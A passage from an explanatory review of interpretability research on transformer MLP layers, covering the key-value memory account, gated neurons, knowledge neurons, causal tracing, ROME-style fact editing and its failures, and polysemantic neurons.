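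Some individual neurons fit the account very well. One in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" followed 92% of the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated its key, such as "owing in large". To find such cases, the researchers took the 100 values with the most confident top predictions. For 46 of them, at least one of the 50 prefixes was followed by the predicted token.

The failure in the lower layers may only reflect the mismatch that also affects the logit lens there, as Geva and colleagues suggest. In that case, the result would not count against the key-value account, but there would be no evidence for the account in those layers.

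### How a layer combines its values

Geva and colleagues found that many neurons in an MLP layer are active at once, whereas a lookup usually finds one entry. On 4,000 prefixes that the model had not seen in training, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a typical layer were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000 at a time. In every layer, for at least about 68% of the prefixes, the top token of the layer's whole output was not the top token of any of its individual values.

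This may sound strange, but it takes only two neurons and three tokens to produce it. Suppose the first neuron's value adds (3, 2, 0) to the scores of tokens A, B and C, and the second neuron's adds (0, 2, 3). Someone labelling these neurons by their top tokens would call them the A neuron and the C neuron. With both activations at 1, the sum is

$$(3, 2, 0) + (0, 2, 3) = (3, 4, 3)$$

and B wins, although neither value ranks it first. More generally, with activations $a$ and $b$, the scores are $3a$, $2a + 2b$ and $3b$, so B wins whenever neither activation is twice the other or more.

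The labels also lead to wrong predictions about interventions. If we ablate the C neuron, only (3, 2, 0) remains and the output changes from B to A. On this input, B scored higher than A only because of the neuron labeled as promoting C. The value vectors contain everything needed to predict this, but each label records only the vector's highest-scoring output.

In the remaining third or so of cases, at least one value did share the layer's top token. That neuron wasn't necessarily responsible, since with thousands of values a match can easily be a coincidence. These cases were also atypical. In 60% of them, the token to be predicted was a very common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix was under five tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, while everything else requires a combination of neurons.

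The layer then adds its output to the residual stream. Usually the stream's top token stayed the same, even though the layer's own top token was different. When the stream's top token did change, it rarely became the layer's, and most often became a third token that neither had ranked first. In the last layer, 66 of 100 such changes were to a word with a quite different meaning, such as from "people" to "same". Geva and colleagues conjectured that an MLP layer might work partly as a veto, pushing down the leading candidate so that another takes its place.

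### Promoting tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested that conjecture in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. When an MLP layer changed the leading token, they measured how the layer's ten largest contributions affected the scores of the tokens that gained and lost the lead. In GPT-2, for tokens that had just taken the lead for good, the highest contribution to the score averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9. For tokens that had just lost the lead, these averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean contribution was close to zero. Tokens mostly lose the lead because the layer raises other tokens' scores above theirs. In the last few layers, however, a small group of value vectors makes some strongly negative contributions.

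The 2022 paper also replaced the strict test of values with a more forgiving one. Instead of checking a value's top token against one continuation, annotators looked for themes among its top 30 tokens. One value in GPT-2 ranked "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" highly. This study did have a random control:

| Share of top tokens that fit a theme | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
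| Random vectors with similar statistics | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole output of a layer, leaving out themes of common words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The themes are more than twice as common as they are in random vectors, and they appear in all layers, but in GPT-2 most of the top tokens fit no theme. The last row is less encouraging, because the model uses the whole output, and the sum is harder to interpret than its parts. In later work, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares value vectors with features that a second network has learned.

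If value vectors promote themes, activating suitable ones should change what the model writes. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten of GPT-2's roughly 36,000 value vectors, whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, compared with 46.9% for a banned-word filter. Activating the vectors also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 21.7 to 25.3.

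This supports a causal claim only about the values. The researchers held the ten activations at 3 whether or not the text matched the keys, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses these neurons to keep its language polite. The size of the effect also depended on which neurons they chose. Ten vectors that an automatic toxicity score had picked as harmless reduced toxic completions by only a tenth.

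### Gated neurons

GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model are old designs. As *Prox* (2026) notes, gated MLPs have largely replaced the kind with one input vector per neuron, and the most common variant, SwiGLU, is in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \operatorname{Swish}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \operatorname{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

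Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero. Four cases show what this does:

| $x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}$ | $x \cdot w_{\text{in}}$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

In the second case, the neuron subtracts its value vector instead of adding it, which undermines the usual way of reading values. Geva and colleagues could rank the vocabulary by a value vector without knowing the activation, because a ReLU activation is never negative and multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the order. A negative activation reverses the order, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

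Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. When the gate is strongly positive, the activation is roughly the product of the two dot products. Writing these as $g$ and $u$, we have

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u + g)^2 - (u - g)^2\right]$$

so the activation is large and positive when $x$ extends far along $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and large and negative when it extends far along $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. These two sums serve as the keys, and the values are the output vector and its opposite. In the Gemma model that they examined most closely, strong activations of the two signs were about equally common. The key-value account survives in this form, with twice as many entries, but as an approximation that holds only for strong activations.

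*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) shows that weak activations can matter. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has weights that suggest it removes the direction for "again" from the residual stream. But in contexts where "again" is a plausible next word, its gate value is slightly negative, and the neuron reinforces "again" instead.

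Gerstner and Schütze also compared the input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons have an output vector that points roughly along or opposite to one of their own input vectors (an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, where unrelated vectors in so large a space would be near zero). In layers 7 to 11, up to half do. Most of these neurons read a direction and, if the gate is open, write a similar one back. This is more like amplifying a signal than retrieving a stored item, but the two can be hard to distinguish, because a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" would show the same kind of similarity. They suspect that many of these neurons add related information in this way, but had not yet tested this by ablation.

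In several of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, both input vectors detect the same thing, even though a neuron's two input vectors are usually almost perpendicular. Two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.7 with (1, 1). Having both conditions makes the neuron more selective, because it has a strong positive activation only where both dot products are positive, which is a quarter of the plane instead of half.

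Gating also makes it harder to say how many entries are active. With ReLU, an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. Some recent models use squared ReLU, including the eight-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, in which *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of activations are zero. That fits the idea of a lookup better than the 50% to 90% in the Wikipedia model. With SwiGLU, almost no activations are exactly zero, and *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports about one in 85 million. Most SwiGLU activations contribute little, though. Dropping the smaller half raised perplexity only from 13.97 to 14.02, and dropping the smallest 80% raised it to 14.96. A researcher can treat a gated layer as having a short list of active entries, but has to choose the cutoff.

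### Arithmetic neurons

The best causal evidence about specific neurons in gated models comes from arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that language models add and multiply using what they call a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to partial patterns, such as a result within some range or with a certain remainder, and many of them together promote the right answer. This is closer to the example with A, B and C than to a table with one entry for each sum.

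Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic when a problem appears as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. For each format, they ranked neurons in the later layers of three Llama 3 models by how much patching each one changed the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied the activations of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including over 97% of those for addition and subtraction.

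These results support the value half of the account better than the key half. A modest set of neurons with fixed output vectors is enough to produce the right answer once the activations are right, but in the failed runs, the same problem in different words did not produce those activations. The results do not fully test the general claim, because the researchers used all three formats to choose the neurons. It is unknown whether the same neurons would matter in a fourth format, such as a table or a receipt. There is no comparable test of the 160 keys in the Wikipedia model on text unlike Wikipedia.

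### Layers built to store facts

Other researchers study how an MLP layer could store facts. They choose the weights by formula instead of training them, so they know exactly what the layer contains.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that follows the key-value account almost literally. Every subject, relation and answer has its own vector of length one, all perpendicular to each other, and the layer uses three neurons for each pair of subject and answer. Suppose Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, and Alice was born in New York. The neuron that stores Boston for Jack has the key "Jack + born in" and the value "Boston". Given the input "Jack + born in", its dot product is 2. The neurons for "Jack + worked in" and "Alice + born in" each match half of the input, so their dot products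 are 1, and both have the value "New York". The activation function squares each dot product, so Boston gets 4 and New York gets 1 + 1 = 2. Without the squaring, they would tie at 2.

Storing one fact per neuron works, but it uses more parameters than necessary. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate that a simple construction of this kind needs parameters in proportion to the number of facts times $d$, the length of the vectors. The theoretical minimum is proportional to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so its MLPs could hold about 459,000 facts at one per neuron. Ignoring constant factors, the minimum would allow millions in a single layer. Several studies they cite found that the number of facts trained language models store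 scales in line with this minimum, which would be impossible if each fact had its own neuron.

Garcia and colleagues describe a layer that does achieve this rate. It is a gated layer without the Swish, with $m$ neurons, and all its input vectors are random. Let $\phi(k)$ be the list of activations that a key $k$ produces. The output matrix is then a sum over all the facts:

$$B = \sum_i v_{f(i)}\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

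where $v_{f(i)}$ is the answer that belongs to key $k_i$. Every fact changes the output vector of every neuron a little. When the layer receives $k_i$, the contributions of fact $i$ add up, while those of the other facts point in all directions and largely cancel. For $F$ facts with randomly placed keys and answers, the right answer beats its closest rival by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

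for some constant $C$. The second term is interference from the other facts, and it grows as the layer fills up.

The entry-per-neuron account would fail completely on this layer. Its input vectors are random numbers that match no pattern, and each output vector is a blend of all the answers. The layer as a whole still works well as a memory, so a layer can store facts even when no individual neuron stores one.

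These results don't establish that Llama or GPT-2 stores facts in the same way. Garcia and colleagues say that their analysis covers constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers. The facts in their main experiments are arbitrary pairings, while real facts follow patterns and some are far more common than others. Training also finds a more efficient solution than their formula, since their best construction needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP that stores the same facts. The MLP may not do all of the storing, either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that if the token vectors can also adapt to the facts, they can be much shorter without requiring a larger MLP, because the arrangement of the vectors stores some of the information.

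Inside a transformer, a fact-storing MLP must also score the right answer well above the alternatives, because attention delivers a noisy version of the key, mixed with traces of other tokens. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer and found that some that answered every clean key correctly failed on the noisy ones.

They also changed facts in a one-layer transformer that had learned to use a fixed MLP storing who wrote which book. They replaced the entire MLP with one that stored a revised list. When they changed 10% of the facts, this method scored 0.999 on a measure that combines getting the new facts right, leaving the others unchanged and handling rephrased prompts. The best method that adjusted the existing weights scored 0.550.

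## Facts as entries that can be located and edited

A stronger claim than the key-value account is that a trained model stores each fact in its own place, which researchers can find and edit to change the fact. Depending on the version of the claim, that place is either a handful of neurons or one MLP layer, or a few adjacent ones. If either version were true, engineers could correct single facts, and an auditor could check that a dangerous fact was gone by inspecting the place that had stored it.

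### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues proposed the first version in 2022 and called the neurons in question knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe the method and test it. It starts from a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and several prompts that express it in different words. For each prompt, every neuron gets a score:

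$$\alpha = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\gamma$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(w)$ is the probability of "Ottawa" when the neuron's activation is $w$. The integral adds up the changes in this probability as the activation rises from zero to $\bar{w}$. Since nothing else varies, the total is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability of "Ottawa" would fall if the activation were set to zero. For example, if the probability is 0.60 at the normal activation and 0.45 at zero, the neuron's score is 0.15.

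The search then keeps the neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts. If that leaves fewer than two neurons or more than five, the researcher moves the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five remain. The procedure could therefore return a short list even if hundreds of neurons contributed to the answer, so the list's length is not evidence that only a few neurons matter.

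To support their claim, Dai and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer fell, while the probabilities of other tokens hardly changed.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues proposed the second version. They located facts with the experiment in which they added noise to the words "Space Needle" and restored one saved vector at a time, a method they call causal tracing. For the vector $v$ at one token and one layer, the result is

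$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy subject, } v \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy subject})$$

Repeating the restoration for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. To measure the MLP layers' contribution, researchers restore only the MLP outputs, usually in several adjacent layers at once. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring a vector could raise it considerably.

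On average, MLP outputs had the largest effects in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues inferred that an MLP layer retrieves the fact at that token, and that attention heads in later layers copy it to the end of the prompt.

### The rank-one edit

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one MLP layer at that point. Let $k$ be the list of all the neuron activations in the layer, and let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, so that the layer adds $Wk$ to the residual stream. ROME treats the whole list $k$ as the key, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for individual neurons. To move the Space Needle to Rome, it proceeds in three steps:

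1. Run the prompt and record the activations $k_*$ at the last token of "Space Needle".
2. Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to find an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

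$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in a large sample of text. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that ROME's update is "rank-one" because the term it adds to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector. This term has the same form as the term for a single fact in the layer that Garcia and colleagues built by formula.

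For any other key $k$, the edit adds the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, scaled according to how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. Ignoring $C$ for simplicity, suppose $k_*$ is (1, 0, 1). A key of (0, 1, 0) does not overlap with it, so the layer's output for that key stays the same. A key of (1, 1, 0) overlaps by half, so its output changes half as much as the Space Needle's. Including $C$ reduces such accidental overlaps by giving less weight to activation patterns common in ordinary text.

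The position of the edit creates another difficulty, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The activations at "Needle" are the same whether the sentence continues "is in downtown" or "is painted", so the edit adds its vector in both cases. *ALOE* (2026) treats what to write and where it should apply as separate problems, and notes that existing editors disturb other facts about the same subject.

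ROME did well on the tests that Meng and colleagues designed. They tested 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in the larger GPT-J, and the edits carried over to rephrased prompts and mostly didn't change answers about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J also produced the new answer every time, but the fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

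### Edits succeed where tracing finds nothing

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also predict where an edit to that particular fact will work. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of this model, and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, spreads its changes over several neighbouring layers. But for many facts, the largest tracing effects were elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

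The edits worked anyway. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer they tried, except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers success was almost unrelated to the tracing effect. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

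The scores were so close to the maximum that, apart from the failures at the last layer, there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its contribution was clearest when they fine-tuned the model on noisy subjects, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than following the tracing results.

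Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". The residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer could override what other layers contribute. They admit this is odd, since swapping a transformer's layers generally ruins it.

The mathematics of the edit makes the result less surprising. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of network, points out that the method relies on treating a linear transformation as an associative memory, which is possible with any linear transformation. An engineer can therefore add an entry to a matrix that never stored the fact. A successful edit at layer 13 shows that the layer can supply the new answer, but the old answer may have come from somewhere else.

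Causal tracing may still be right about where information is during a run. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that recall also depends on early-to-middle MLP layers at that token in models that generate text by filling in blanks rather than from left to right. But tracing has held up less well as a guide to where to edit. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several studies in which editing later MLP or attention layers worked better than editing early MLP layers.

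### The same search finds grammar

Niu and colleagues checked whether Dai's search finds anything specific to facts. They ran it on BERT with sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model has to choose between "those" and "that". The search found one neuron for plurals, which appeared in the results for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". It also found one for singulars, which appeared for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of the pairings with "that". Both neurons were in the upper layers, where the search also finds neurons for facts.

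Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, and also "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. By the standards Dai and colleagues used for facts, this is a good result. But "scattered" also became less likely, even though it can grammatically precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words usually accompany plural nouns, not only the grammatical rule.

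The effect was also too weak to change most answers. Without the neurons, BERT's accuracy on these sentences fell from 100% to 94.8%, and it fell by less in three similar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

A search that finds grammar isn't necessarily faulty, because a model has to store grammar somewhere too. The weak effects are a bigger problem, because even the highest-scoring neuron can contribute only a small part of what determines the answer.

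### Edits fail when the wording changes

ROME almost always changes the answer to the prompt it edits, but the change often doesn't carry over to related prompts. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". On larger sets of reversed statements and synonyms, ROME succeeded much less often than on the edited prompts, where its success rate was 96% to 100%.

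Other tests check whether editing a fact also changes the model's answers to questions that depend on it. If an edit changes the engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also place his university in Boston instead of Dublin. Yao and colleagues found that editing methods succeeded about 50% of the time on such questions, compared with about 90% on simple rephrasings.

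Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, changed how edits are tested. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. For example, one question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. In the usual test, the model receives each correct token before it predicts the next, so even if it gets "Horacio" wrong, it still sees "Horacio" before it produces "Coppola". The test also stops once the output is as long as the right answer, and gives credit for partial matches. In the realistic version, the model writes its own answer and decides when to stop, and another language model judges the answer.

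| Method, on Llama-2-7b-chat | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average in the realistic test was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. This average understates how well ROME and MEMIT do because it includes the three lowest-scoring methods, which don't look for where the model stores a fact. MEND trains a second network to propose changes to the weights, while WISE and GRACE put new facts in added modules. GRACE and WISE lost most of their points because their models gave the right answer and then added false information.

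ROME did better on CounterFact, the dataset from its original paper. In the realistic test, it succeeded on 84% to 88% of the edited prompts, depending on the model, but only 42% to 49% of the rephrased ones. Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits, and the average success rate across methods fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row.

### "English" and "not English"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried an even simpler change of wording. In one example, about the French actress Danielle Darrieux, an edit teaches the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". The edited model should not answer "English" to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing with "is not English" and testing with "is". They applied nine methods, all derived from ROME's approach, to Llama-3-8B,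 with 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows how often the model produced the new answer ("English" in this example), as a range across methods.

| Edited with | Tested with | Multi-CounterFact | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 96–98% | 65–78% |
| "is English" | "is not" | 67–77% | 4–8% |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 96–98% | 59–74% |
| "is not English" | "is" | 76–86% | 34–56% |

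On Multi-CounterFact, the word "not" made surprisingly little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits create a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" that bypasses the meaning of the sentence. They compare this shortcut to an adversarial attack, such as a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda that makes a classifier label it a gibbon.

The way the edit works would explain such a shortcut. The activations at "Darrieux" are identical in the two prompts because "is" and "is not" come later, so the edit has the same key and adds the same vector in both. The search for $v_*$ only requires that "English" comes next, and a vector that raises the score of "English" in every context meets this requirement. Later layers could still take "not" into account, but the edit does not help them do so.

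These numbers call for caution. Liu and colleagues report no scores for the unedited model on the negated prompts, and language models sometimes respond as if "not" were absent, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with editing. The problem is also not universal. On Wiki-Counterfact, the model rarely gave the new answer after "is not" when the edit had used "is".

In another test, which avoids negation, they asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3-8B answered "true" in 46% to 77% of cases, depending on the editing method, and Qwen2.5-7B in 27% to 37%. A model can therefore produce "English" when prompted and still reject the statement that her mother tongue is English.

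### How models recall a fact

If a fact isn't stored in a single place, a model must recall it in some other way. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to explain completely how Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 athletes whose sports the model recalls correctly. In the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name is two tokens, and neither is enough on its own to identify the player.

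The team could describe the overall route. The first two attention layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Five MLP layers then turn the combination into a vector from which a linear probe can read "basketball". Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. This fits Meng and colleagues' proposal of early recall at the subject's last token.

But the team couldn't explain how the five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, map a name to a sport. No single neuron or layer was responsible. The probe's accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer, which counts against a clean split between early layers that identify the person and later layers that look up the sport.

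The researchers came to think there might be nothing more to find. A network that recognises handwritten digits can use intermediate properties such as edges, because edges help it recognise digits that weren't in its training data. But knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. When a task is pure memorisation, no general property of the input helps, so there is no reason to expect the neurons in between to represent one.

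One can still describe each neuron exactly. If a neuron's output is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it computes

$$3 \times \text{[is LeBron James]} + 1 \times \text{[is Aaron Judge]} + \dots$$

and the network adds up thousands of such tables so that the right sport gets the highest total. This is true of any network on any finite list of inputs. Like the key-value equation, it is an algebraic claim that no experiment could refute, and it is as long as the list of athletes.

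The argument applies fully only to pure memorisation, and recalling athletes' sports is not entirely memorisation. A probe that sees only the last token of a name can predict the sport better than chance, and the name's cultural origin may also hint at the sport. The team also had far fewer facts than neurons, so it is hard to rule out a pattern that a larger set would have revealed.

The later stages of recall are easier to interpret, but a fact doesn't have a single location there either. *Summing Up the Facts*, by Chughtai and colleagues, finds that several independent mechanisms each add to the score of the right answer. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, while others attend to the words about the relation and raise the scores of countries in general. Suppose,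 using invented numbers, that the first group adds 3 each to "Rome" and "Italy", and the second adds 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gets the highest total, with 5 against 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Spain", although neither group alone scores it above all the others.

If recall works like this, part of the score for "Italy" does not depend on the Colosseum. Removing everything the model has stored about the building would leave a general preference for countries, and removing the heads that promote countries would affect every question of this type, so neither change would remove only this fact.

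Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, are more optimistic about individual neurons. They interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, rather than only by the text that activates it. They find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are spread across many neurons and still readable.

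One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron's output is easy to label, but the neuron doesn't store either fact. It supplies a word used in both answers, and something else in the model has to determine when to use it. Switching the neuron off to remove the fact about the Gospel might also damage the one about the password cracker.

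This is compatible with the DeepMind team's failure to work out how early layers turn a name into information about a person. Shone and Dunlap instead describe how neurons promote the answer, and those neurons may well be interpretable even if the steps that activate them are not.

### Whether failed edits count against storage

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They argue that someone who knows that Rome is the capital of Canada must also know that Canada's capital is Rome. The editing method ROME clearly doesn't insert knowledge in that sense.

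However, the key-value account doesn't imply that editing one association will change related ones. A memory that returns "Rome" for the key "Canada" needn't return anything about Canada for the key "Rome". That would be a separate entry, and ROME didn't write one. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" may also produce different activations, in which case they are different keys. We would expect these failures from a memory that stores one-way associations between patterns. They count against the idea that a fact is a single entry, but the layers could still contain entries.

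A failed edit also doesn't show that the fact was stored somewhere else. Garcia and colleagues knew their MLP stored a list of books and authors because they had put it there, yet adjusting the MLP's weights worked much less well than replacing the whole MLP. Entries that share the same weights are hard to change one at a time.

Successful edits are just as hard to interpret. ROME works even at layers where tracing finds little, which suggests that an edit can override an old fact without removing it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes this kind of "superficial editing" as an unsolved problem. The output changes, but the model can't reason with the new fact. Methods for deleting dangerous information may have a similar weakness, since *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) finds that most of those it tests appear to hide the information instead.

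The evidence therefore supports the claim that early-to-middle MLP layers, at the end of a name, contribute much of the recall of facts about whatever the name refers to. Edits show a causal effect too, but only that a change at that point can produce a chosen answer to a chosen prompt. The general claim that facts are entries that can be located and edited fails whenever an edited model gives its old answer to a reversed, rephrased or true-or-false version of the same question. A better editing method might one day pass all of these tests, but to show that it had changed the original entry, its developers would still have to rule out that the old fact was intact elsewhere in the model and merely overridden.

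## Neurons as units with one meaning

The neuron that supplies "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer is hard to label. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to, or does, several apparently unrelated things, and monosemantic if it has a single meaning. For years, most of the field thought polysemantic neurons were so common that there was little point in studying neurons one at a time. In several studies from 2026, researchers argue that most neurons are fairly easy to understand. The disagreement is partly about how models work and partly about what counts as one meaning.

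### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. To check whether these have some shape in common, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature.

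Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. Even so, after thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues thought the typical one was understandable.

The first results from language models were much worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An annotator scored a sample of the neurons for interpretability on a rubric that went up to 14, using examples from the full range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score was 12 for features that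 a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had extracted from the same neurons.

Bricken and colleagues also had a language model read an explanation of each neuron and judge whether the neuron would make a given token more likely. The model was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for the SAE's features, where guessing would have given 50%. Another 2023 project, at OpenAI, did no better with neurons. Cammarata, who started that project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

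The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons. But neurons can be polysemantic without it, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy model. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average losses (a measure of how badly the model predicts) are

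$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A and B, even if A and B are unrelated. This matters for the later debate because neurons could be polysemantic even if superposition is the wrong explanation.

### Circuits made of neurons

By the mid-2020s, researchers tracing how a model performs a task mostly built their circuits from learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice rested on unfair comparisons between features and neurons.

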